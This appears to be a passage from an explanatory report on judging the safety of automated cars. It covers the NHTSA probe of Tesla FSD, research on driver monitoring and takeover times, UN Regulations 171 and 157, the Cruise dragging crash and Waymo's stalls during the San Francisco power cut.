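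Nine crashes don't show how often the software fails. A driver who gets a timely warning and takes over has no crash to report, so the list leaves out the successes. It may also leave out failures, because Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently. The crashes do show that the software can fail in ordinary conditions such as glare.

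Tesla's system is supervised, so the driver is legally responsible for noticing fog and taking over, but this assumes that drivers can tell when the cameras can no longer see well enough. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026), NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that visibility was too poor for the cameras, or may not have known that it was their job to step in. The agency also asked Tesla whether several public statements were accurate, including one by Elon Musk that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

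To examine the balance between misses and false alarms, NHTSA's letter also requests the numbers of correct and false alarms for two versions of the detection software, the threshold each version uses, and any increase in misses caused by changes to reduce needless braking. NHTSA asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A quieter alert is easier to overlook, and fewer false alarms might justify a louder one. NHTSA also wants everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras.

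Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on the crashes, the alerts and needless braking. NHTSA must carry out an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the analysis as still under way.

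The public may never see the most useful figures. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asks NHTSA to keep the marked parts of the company's first response secret permanently, on the grounds that competitors would benefit from them. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) says that a later response has no public version. Without the counts of correct and false alarms, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can work out how often an alert is right or how often the cameras fail without one.

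## Whether a person can safely supervise the car

In a supervised car, the driver is the last protection against perception errors, including those the car's monitors miss. The operator in Tempe failed at this because she was watching her phone. Research on people who monitor machines suggests that many drivers more careful than she was would also find the job hard.

### Why watching is hard

People who watch for a rare event usually get worse at spotting it within about half an hour. Each uneventful trip also gives a driver another reason to trust the car and look elsewhere. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) cites decades of research across several industries that found people monitor automation poorly and become complacent.

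In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes failed. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. The difference disappeared when they only had to watch the gauges, which suggests that they had been giving their attention to the other tasks. A driver supervising an automated car may likewise turn their attention to a phone or food.

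A better system can make supervision worse. The introduction to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rules for supervised systems, warns that drivers are likely to trust a better system more and supervise it less. The effect on safety depends on two numbers:

crashes per mile = dangerous errors per mile × share of errors that the driver fails to correct

Suppose one version of a system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles, and the driver corrects 99.9 percent of them. That gives one crash per million miles. An improved version makes errors 100 times less often, once every 100,000 miles, but its driver has stopped paying close attention and corrects only 80 percent. That gives one crash per 500,000 miles, twice the rate of the first version.

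The improved version also gives the driver little practice at correcting it. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to correct the first version every month, but the improved version only about once in eight years. If the driver stopped supervising altogether, the system could make no more than one dangerous error per million miles to be as safe as the first version was with supervision. These figures are invented, but they show why fewer errors by the system do not guarantee fewer crashes.

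### What drivers do over a month

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, studied 29 drivers in the Boston area who each used a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system steers and controls speed but requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Analysts used video to measure how often drivers did things that occupied their eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or holding a phone. They counted only driving above 25 mph on motorway-type roads.

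Volvo's dealer updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The table shows the percentage of driving time with such a distraction.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 16.8 | 5.7 | 18.8 |
| After the steering update (10) | 12.8 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 24.7 |
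| After the steering and warning updates (9) | 15.2 | 18.7 | 31.8 | 33.7 |

In the two earlier groups, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled. But in the last two weeks those groups used the system for only 1.0 and 0.6 hours in total, so a few long meals or phone sessions could account for much of the rise. The last group used it for 26 hours over the month and was distracted about a third of the time from the start. That group's training had also emphasised the system's benefits, while the other groups had heard more about its limits. Drivers in all three groups chose when to switch the system on, and they may have done so when the road was easy.

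IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that, after a month, drivers were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist as when driving manually. This figure comes from an earlier analysis of the first group in the same research programme, so it is not independent confirmation.

Drivers also learn how to keep an attention monitor from escalating its warnings. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study of 14 people who had never used partial automation and drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per mile rose by 26 percent, while escalated warnings fell by 64 percent.

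Although escalations fell, the drivers looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often in the seconds around each reminder. They had learned to respond to the reminder in time, then go back to what they were doing. With 14 volunteers, the study cannot show how common this is among Tesla owners, but it does show that a fall in escalated alerts is poor evidence of attention.

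### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

A distracted driver with a good system could still crash less than an attentive driver without one, so crash records matter as well as driver behaviour. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, studies insurance claims. HLDI (2019) reported early evidence that Nissan's supervised system, ProPILOT Assist, was preventing crashes.

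HLDI's later work did not support that. According to IIHS (2024), Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles, and adding ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction. BMWs with warning and braking had 13 percent fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25 percent fewer, but adding the supervised system brought no significant further reduction.

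A system's safety benefit could easily go unnoticed in claims data. Interstates accounted for 26 percent of miles driven in the US in 2021 but only 10 percent of crashes. If a system halved the interstate crash rate while in use, and drivers used it for half of their interstate miles, total crashes would fall by only 2.5 percent.

*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) therefore looked at the crashes that such systems might prevent, on the roads where people use them. The study combined police reports from 17 states with mileage estimated from odometer readings. On these roads, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62 percent fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues with no crash avoidance features. Rogues with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control but no ProPILOT Assist had 54 percent fewer.

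The extra reduction probably did not come from the system. Cicchino found similar differences on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely switch it on. The differences were largest in the dark, and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights. BMW's supervised system had no significant effect on crashes in which a car left its lane. Cicchino also cites a study of General Motors' Super Cruise that found no meaningful difference in crash risk.

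This evidence does not show that supervised automation makes driving more dangerous. The Nissan and BMW data do not record whether the system was on during a crash, and the cars date from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better. But a developer that presents its supervised system as a safety feature needs evidence from that system. The evidence that emergency features improve safety is much stronger. In March, CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance Claims* (2026) reported reductions in insurance claims of up to 39 percent for cars that combined several such features.

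### Ways to keep a driver engaged

Carmakers use four main safeguards, often in combination. The figures in the table come from the month-long Tesla study.

| Safeguard | How it works | Evidence for it | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering-wheel sensor | Measures the slight turning force of a hand on the wheel | Drivers responded to a reminder in about three seconds on average | A nudge satisfies it wherever the driver is looking, and about half the warnings went to people with a hand on the wheel |
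| Eye-tracking camera | Estimates where the driver is looking | Detects a long look away directly (not tested in the Tesla study) | A phone in line with the road, sunglasses, a covered lens |
| Escalating alerts | Become louder or more insistent until the driver responds | Only 72 warnings escalated | Drivers can learn to respond just in time |
| Lock-out | Disables the system for the rest of the trip | Ends misuse of the system for that trip | Comes late, and one driver triggered 12 of the 16 lock-outs |

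In an IIHS survey that CBT News reports, about 40 percent of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said the system had at some point locked them out for inattention, meaning it switched off and would not restart.

Cameras are better than wheel sensors, but two crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-Es in early 2024 show how they can fail. Both cars were in Ford's hands-free mode, BlueCruise, and hit stationary vehicles at night without braking.

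In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a stationary car, whose driver died. In the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford covered 167 metres. Its driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and glanced at the road after each look, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Ford's system gave a warning only after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and each glance at the road restarted the count.

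The system warned the San Antonio driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact, but the NTSB estimates that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away from the road. A warning can make a driver look back at the road briefly without making him attentive enough to recognise a stopped car.

In the Philadelphia crash, which killed two people, the camera system recorded the driver as looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact. She was probably using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another person in the same position in the same model of car, the system consistently classified looking at the phone as looking at the road. The driver was also impaired by alcohol and doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, so better monitoring might not have prevented the crash.

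Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, sets stricter tests. For its top ratings, a system must warn the driver after three seconds of looking away. It must also detect when the driver looks away for a total of ten seconds within any 30, and the driver must look at the road for two seconds to reset the clock. By the NTSB's estimate, the San Antonio driver had exceeded the ten-second limit.

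When IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 supervised systems in 2024, only one, from Lexus, earned an "acceptable" rating, according to Claims Journal. InsuranceNewsNet's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that BMW's system did not react when testers covered the camera or the driver's face. Ford's reacted immediately, but did not detect when the driver's hands were busy with something else.

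A camera can't detect whether a person who is looking at the road is thinking about it. An examiner should therefore ask how accurately the camera tracks drivers' eyes, and also how often ordinary drivers respond in time to a staged hazard after using the system for several weeks.

### What UN Regulation 171 requires

Regulation 171 took effect in September 2024 and covers "driver control assistance systems". The driver remains responsible throughout, and the car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes. The table shows the latest moments at which the car must act if the driver looks away from the road and doesn't look back, and the distance covered at 130 km/h (81 mph).

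| Seconds after looking away | What the car must do | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ask the driver to look at the road | 181 metres |
| 8 | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 289 metres |
| 13 | Tell the driver to take control at once | 469 metres |
| 18 | Start bringing itself to a safe stop | 650 metres |

If the driver's hands leave the wheel, the car must tell the driver within five seconds to put them back, or within ten if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. The 2024 text left its paragraphs on hands-free driving blank, to be filled in by later rules. If the driver's neglect makes the car start more than one such stop, the system must stay off for the rest of the trip.

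UNECE's rules on short glances leave much to the manufacturer. A look at the road must last at least 0.2 seconds to count, and all three of the San Antonio driver's glances would count. Manufacturers must also have a strategy for repeated looks away, but UNECE sets no cumulative limit like Euro NCAP's ten seconds. Two approved cars can therefore differ greatly in how much distraction they allow.

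The regulation also forbids manufacturers from misleading customers about what a system can do, and from letting drivers set the car to keep a chosen margin above the speed limit. Both rules became important in Tesla's case.

### Tesla's recall and two crashes

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States because, as it told NHTSA, Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but sent out a software update that made visual alerts more prominent, added checks and allowed the car to suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

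Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8 percent, by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't show whether drivers now pay attention. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a query into whether the update was adequate, citing crashes of updated cars and its own tests. A timeline that Digital Trends published in October 2026 lists no outcome for the query.

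Since 2024, Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera to monitor drivers. According to its owner's manual, camera monitoring does not activate in poor light, when something covers the lens, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026, someone filmed a Tesla driver in large sunglasses who appeared to be asleep while the car travelled at about 100 km/h on a Canadian highway with two children inside.

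Tesla has been held partly responsible for a crash in which the driver was not paying attention. In 2019, a driver in Florida who was using Autopilot reached for a phone he had dropped, and his car killed a young woman. In August 2025 a jury put most of the blame on the driver but assigned 33 percent to Tesla, which owed about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The verdict concerns one crash and doesn't show how often such crashes happen.

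The crash in Fairfield, California, raises the same issue, but less is certain about it. Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into closed lanes of Interstate 80, past cones, flares and flashing lights, and hit a parked patrol car. The crash seriously injured two officers, who later left hospital, according to NDTV's *Sleeping Driver Using Tesla's Self-Driving Mode Crashes Into Police Car* (2026). The California Highway Patrol confirmed these events and released dashcam footage.

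The 22-year-old driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. According to Digital Trends, investigators had not independently confirmed that the system was active, and the Highway Patrol had not released the car's model or software version. If his account is right, the system failed to respond to a closed road, and the driver monitoring failed to stop the car before it got there. The car's logs may also show how long he had been asleep, which matters because even a car that meets Regulation 171 may travel for 18 seconds before it begins to stop.

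### The European decision on Full Self-Driving

Tesla argues that supervised driving is much safer than manual driving. In September it reported that its European drivers had 4.1 times fewer accidents when supervising the system than when driving by hand, over 100 million kilometres in five countries. No independent body had audited the figures, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne*.

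The type of road could explain much of that difference. US figures for 2021 imply that there were about three times as many crashes per mile off the interstates as on them. If drivers used the system mainly on motorways and drove by hand in towns, it would look far safer even if it prevented no crashes. The distance driven is also too short to compare death rates, since human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over it at the average US rate.

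The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave the system provisional approval on 10 April 2026, after 18 months of testing. The RDW relied on Regulation 171 and on Article 39 of the EU's approval law, which UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* (2026) describes as an exemption for new technology that does not comply with existing rules. In June, the RDW said that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", as TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reports. This is mildly reassuring, but how much so depends on which incidents the RDW counts as relevant.

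Much of the opposition concerns speeding. Sweden's transport agency wanted the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed a setting that lets the car exceed the speed limit. After talks with Germany, Tesla reduced the maximum margin over the limit from 50 percent to 10 percent. France refused national approval in July because the car could follow faster traffic at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, but has allowed road tests since September.

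By early December, 12 EU countries, including the Netherlands, allowed the system. EU-wide approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, with 65 percent of the EU's population. The 12 have 28.6 percent, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). Adding Germany, which supports approval, would bring the total to 47.1 percent. Adding France as well would bring it to 62.4 percent and 14 countries, still short of both thresholds.

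The committee of national experts discussed the request in June and October without voting. ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026) reports that the European Commission moved the next meeting from 1 to 15 December. The agenda allows for a vote but does not guarantee one. According to the Danish road authority, cited by TechCentral.ie, if the EU rejects the request, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months and the national approvals based on it will end too.

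## Whether a person can take control back, and what happens if nobody does

Under conditional automation, the driver may read or watch a film, so deciding whether to trust the car requires knowing how quickly and how well that person can resume driving after a takeover request. If nobody responds, the car must stop safely on its own. A driverless car must do this whenever it can't continue, because it has no driver to take over.

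### From the request to steady driving

When a takeover request sounds, the driver looks up at the road, puts down whatever they are holding and takes the wheel. They still have to work out what is around the car before they can steer and brake sensibly. Most experiments measure only the time until the driver first presses a pedal or turns the wheel, which may come before the driver understands the scene.

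*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies, with 4,556 participants in total. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table shows how much the time changed in studies that compared two conditions.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
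|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 seconds |
| Looking at something, with hands free | +0.29 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 seconds |
| A sound instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound come from five or fewer studies each. Holding a device has such a large effect partly because moving the arms back to the wheel can take longer than noticing the takeover request. Zhang and colleagues advise against allowing handheld devices where urgent takeovers can occur.

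A slow takeover is not always bad. Drivers took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time, probably because they used the extra time to check their mirrors and sit up. In some experiments that gave drivers little time, they responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

The average of 2.72 seconds is a poor guide to how much time to allow. Nearly all the studies took place in simulators, many participants practised several takeovers, and the averages left out people who never responded. Crashes also depend on the slowest drivers. If takeover times had a median of 3 seconds and a typical skewed (log-normal) spread, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the average would be 3.4 seconds, but about 1 driver in 125 would take more than 10.

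Closing the eyes for an experiment does not reproduce sleep. A person who has just woken may stay groggy for minutes, and one who is deeply asleep may not hear the request to take control.

Drivers take much longer to drive well again than to touch the controls. In a 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. A later meta-analysis by Weaver and DeLucia (2022), which covered both the timing and quality of takeovers, found that non-driving activities made takeovers worse, particularly activities that use the same abilities as driving. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time*, which combined 42 papers, sorts such activities by their visual, auditory, manual and mental demands. Typing a message, for example, occupies the eyes and hands, unlike listening to the radio.

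### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows conditional automation at up to 130 km/h (81 mph) on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The table shows what happens when a driver doesn't answer a takeover request at that speed, assuming that the car keeps its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the limit it should normally aim to stay within.

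| Seconds after the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Signals by light and by sound or vibration, and stops films and games on its own screens | 0 metres |
| 4 | Has made the signal more urgent, with vibration | 144 metres |
| 10 | May begin to stop | 361 metres |
| 19 | Comes to a standstill | 524 metres |

The system must keep driving during the request, though it may slow down. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request begins before starting an ordinary stop, but the regulation sets no deadline for starting one. After a severe failure, it may begin stopping at once.

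If the driver has only taken hold of the wheel, the car must check that they are attentive before it gives up control. A look at the road or the mirrors is enough to pass this check, but it doesn't show that the driver has understood what is there. Once the system switches off, it must not hand over to another function that keeps steering or controlling speed. A person who was reading seconds earlier therefore has to take over all the driving, although the car may briefly help with steering corrections.

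The car also monitors whether the driver can respond. It must issue a takeover request if the driver unbuckles or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has seen at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If the driver is deemed unavailable, the car gives a warning, and after 15 seconds without a response it must issue a takeover request.

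Someone who falls asleep could therefore travel for 55 seconds (30 + 15 + 10) before the car begins to stop, and for 9 more while it brakes. At 130 km/h, that is more than 2 kilometres. The system is supposed to be driving safely the whole time, so the delay is less alarming than it would be in a supervised car.

### Which hazards a car can announce in time

A car at 130 km/h covers 361 metres in ten seconds, but the regulation requires its sensors to detect objects only up to 150 metres ahead. How much warning a driver gets therefore depends on how the car gets information about the hazard.

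| Reason for the request | How the car learns of it | Likely warning at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| End of the permitted stretch of road | Stored map | As long as the developer chooses |
| Roadworks that are already on the map | Map update | As long as the developer chooses |
| Fog bank | Weather data, or sensors on the way in | Minutes or almost nothing |
| Stationary lorry | Sensors with a range of 150 metres | 4 seconds |
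| Load falling from the vehicle ahead | Sensors | A second or two |
| Failed sensor or computer | Self-check | None |

For events known in advance, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before reaching them if nobody responds. On the figures above, that means at least 524 metres away. For unexpected events, the car only has to issue the request when it detects them.

The person cannot be the main protection against unexpected hazards such as a stationary lorry. If the car detected the lorry at 150 metres and waited for an average driver to take over, it would travel 98 metres in the 2.72 seconds before the driver acted. Only 52 metres would remain, and stopping at 7 metres per second squared takes 93. A car that brakes by itself at 5 metres per second squared needs 130 metres, so it can stop in time if it begins within about half a second. The regulation therefore requires the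 system to stop for a blocked lane by itself.

Longer-range sensors would help, but at 361 metres the lidar in the earlier example would put only one or two beams per row on a car. If the system never detects the lorry, or never detects that its view has degraded, the driver gets no request to take over.

An examiner should therefore ask for a list of everything that triggers a request for the driver to take over, with the warning time for each. United Nations rules already require manufacturers to declare these situations and to equip the car to record the reason for each request. Those records could show how often drivers failed to respond, and how often the car could have detected the reason for the request earlier.

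### Conditional systems in 2026

BMW and Mercedes were the only companies offering conditional automation in Germany, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, and both have since retreated from it. electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026) reports that the Mercedes system, Drive Pilot, needed good weather and a vehicle ahead to follow, and gave drivers ten seconds to respond. BMW is replacing its system with a supervised one that should cost about €1,450, roughly a quarter of the old price, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026).

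In February, consumers could not buy China's two approved models either, and only pilot operators could drive them, according to a manager at Changan, one of the makers, quoted in AFPBB News' *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩*. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国工信部司长：自动驾驶即将进入商业化推广阶段* (2026) reports that a ministry official said on 22 October that work on a second group of approvals was under way. Volkswagen's permit for Hefei covers testing and not sales, as Lambert (2026) stresses in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*.

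| System | Where | Top speed | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes Drive Pilot | German motorways | 95 km/h | Paused |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | German motorways | 60 km/h | Dropped from the revised 7 Series |
| BAIC Arcfox Alpha S | Designated roads in Beijing | 80 km/h | Pilot operators only |
| Changan saloon | Congested traffic in Chongqing | 50 km/h | Pilot operators only |
| Volkswagen | Hefei | Not announced | Road testing |

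More such systems may follow. SAE Media's *Mercedes Unveils S-Class Amidst Celebrating 140 Years* reported that the new S-Class would have a Level 3 system by the end of the year. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, reports that General Motors plans to introduce its version on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and then extend it to other models, with no date for the wider release.

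China has also written a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4, GB 44721-2026. Its final text appeared by 1 September, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and specifies when a car must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre and how it must perform the manoeuvre, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

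Too few cars with conditional automation are in use for crash records to show how ordinary owners cope with takeover requests, so the case for the technology still rests mostly on simulator studies.

### When stopping is dangerous

A minimal risk manoeuvre is the series of actions that brings a car to a minimal risk condition. That condition may still be risky, for example if a driverless car stops in a motorway lane at night. A driver approaching at 65 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 104 metres to stop, and dipped headlights may not reveal an unlit car that far away. In both Ford crashes described in the previous section, the victims died after a car hit a stationary vehicle.

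The safest place to stop is often the hardest for the car to reach. A car can stop in its lane with little more than working brakes. To reach the hard shoulder, it must also steer and detect the traffic beside it, and to reach a car park it needs nearly all its driving functions. A fault that forces the car to stop may also prevent it from moving out of the way. UN Regulation 157 therefore allows a conditional system to exceed 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

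Developers deal with this by duplicating equipment. Changan's approved car has backups for seven functions, including sensing, power, braking and steering, according to AFPBB News. If the main computer or the steering fails, a backup slows the car to a stop. Backups do not help if the equipment works but the software chooses the wrong manoeuvre.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal in central San Francisco. The impact threw her into the next lane, in the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked only just before it hit her, at about 19 mph, and then stopped with her underneath. The Nissan's driver fled.

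The Cruise car then moved off again. Its software had misjudged the woman's position and classified the crash as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to clear the lane. It tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph, and stopped when it detected a wheel slipping. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that a side camera had shown the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

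Pulling over makes sense after a scrape with another car but is a terrible response when a person may be under the vehicle, and the car had poor information about which of the two had happened. A safer rule would keep the car still after any impact until someone has confirmed that nobody is trapped, though this would block more lanes after minor bumps.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. It estimated that without the fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven only about 5 million driverless miles, so waiting for the fault to appear on the road was not a good way to find it.

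More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. In the meetings, employees did not mention the dragging. They tried to play a video of the whole event, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles maintained that the video it saw ended at the first stop. The department learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

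Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators but did not find that employees had set out to deceive them. In 2024, however, Cruise admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. It had already accepted a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

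For someone judging a driverless car, the omission matters as much as the software fault. Regulators depend on developers for crash video and data, so they need the right to the complete recording.

### What remote staff can do

Remote staff usually have a limited role in preventing such mistakes. Waymo's "fleet response" agents answer a car's queries when its software cannot interpret a situation with confidence, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An agent might confirm that a traffic light is out or that a lane is closed. The agent does not steer or brake, so the car must still avoid a pedestrian who steps out after the agent has answered.

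Some companies go further and let staff drive a car remotely. Remote driving needs stronger evidence because a lost connection leaves the car without its driver. A developer that mentions "remote support" should say whether it means remote driving.

Remote assistance is too slow for emergencies. At 30 mph a car travels 7 metres during half a second of network delay, and 134 metres in the ten seconds a person might need to study the scene and reply. The car therefore has to be safe while it waits. It usually waits by stopping, so the number of staff matters because it affects how long the car stays stopped.

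Cruise said in 2023 that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Such a ratio works if few cars need help at once. Take an invented fleet of 1,000 cars with 25 assistants, each of whom can answer two requests a minute:

1. The staff can answer 25 × 2 × 60, or 3,000 requests an hour.
2. On a normal day, each car makes two requests an hour. That is 2,000 in total, and the staff keep up.
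3. During a power cut, each moving car makes six requests an hour, or 6,000 in total. A queue forms.
4. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the queue stops growing when about 500 cars are waiting and the other 500 make 3,000 requests an hour. Each request then takes about ten minutes.

Requests per car have only tripled, but half the fleet is stopped. On a real street, the stopped cars would also hold up traffic and create new problems for the cars still moving.

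### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send staff a request to confirm before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog and delayed responses. Waymo then suspended its service in the area and had the cars pull over and park.

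SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, roughly one for every five signals that Waymo reports crossing. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times and that at least three cars hindered emergency services. Those cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

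Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right but incomplete. Each car was following a cautious rule that had worked in smaller outages, but a rule that is safe for one car can be unsafe when hundreds follow it at once. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to move particular cars first, which is hard if they handle each car separately.

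*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the outage also disrupted mobile networks, and more staff cannot help a car that has lost its connection. In a larger disaster, such as an earthquake or a fire, hundreds of stranded cars could obstruct the streets when people most need them clear.

Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross intersections more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should reduce the queue, but it also removes a check by staff. An examiner should ask how often staff had told a car not to go, because each refusal may have prevented a mistake that the car would now make.

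At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption and described better training and a system for ranking urgent problems. According to SFCTA, it declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, how long its cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have more capacity. Without those figures, a city cannot work out how many cars would stall in the next power cut. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Insurance Journal that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote operations. A useful rule would require developers to show, before adding cars, that they can clear their fleet from the road when many cars request help at once and when none can connect.

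## Presenting the evidence for approval

A developer seeking approval for an automated car may have millions of simulated runs, thousands of labelled recordings and years of driving logs, but these results alone do not show why the car is safe enough for particular streets. Many regulators therefore want a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes the argument from the documents behind it, because a developer can collect documents without showing how they establish an absence of unreasonable risk.

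### A small safety case

Suppose a developer wants to show that its driverless car detects pedestrians at night on city streets. That claim is too vague to test, so engineers first work out what the car needs from its perception. *The missing link* (2021) cites a study that did this for pedestrian crossings. The study started from the requirement that the car stop when someone is crossing and concluded that perception must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres.

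Engineers can work out the detection distance in the same way. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), a car that takes half a second to respond travels 6.7 metres before it slows. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, it then needs 13.4² / 12, or 15 metres. The total is about 22 metres, and the developer rounds it up to 25 to allow for errors in position. The claim becomes:

*On lit streets in the chosen districts, after dark, in dry weather and at up to 30 mph, this software version detects at least 999 in 1,000 pedestrians who are in plain view and heading for the car's path before they are 25 metres away.*

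The table shows how the developer might support the claim. The evidence is invented.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 25 metres is enough to stop | 300 braking tests | Brakes and tyres in service are as good as those in the tests |
| The network detects people in time on recordings | 3,000 pedestrians from nights not used in training, with no late detections | The labels include every pedestrian |
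| The recordings resemble the streets where the car will drive | Comparison of lighting, clothing and road layout | Next winter will be like the last one |
| The complete car responds as expected | 200 track runs with adult and child dummies, with no collisions | Dummies look like people to the sensors |
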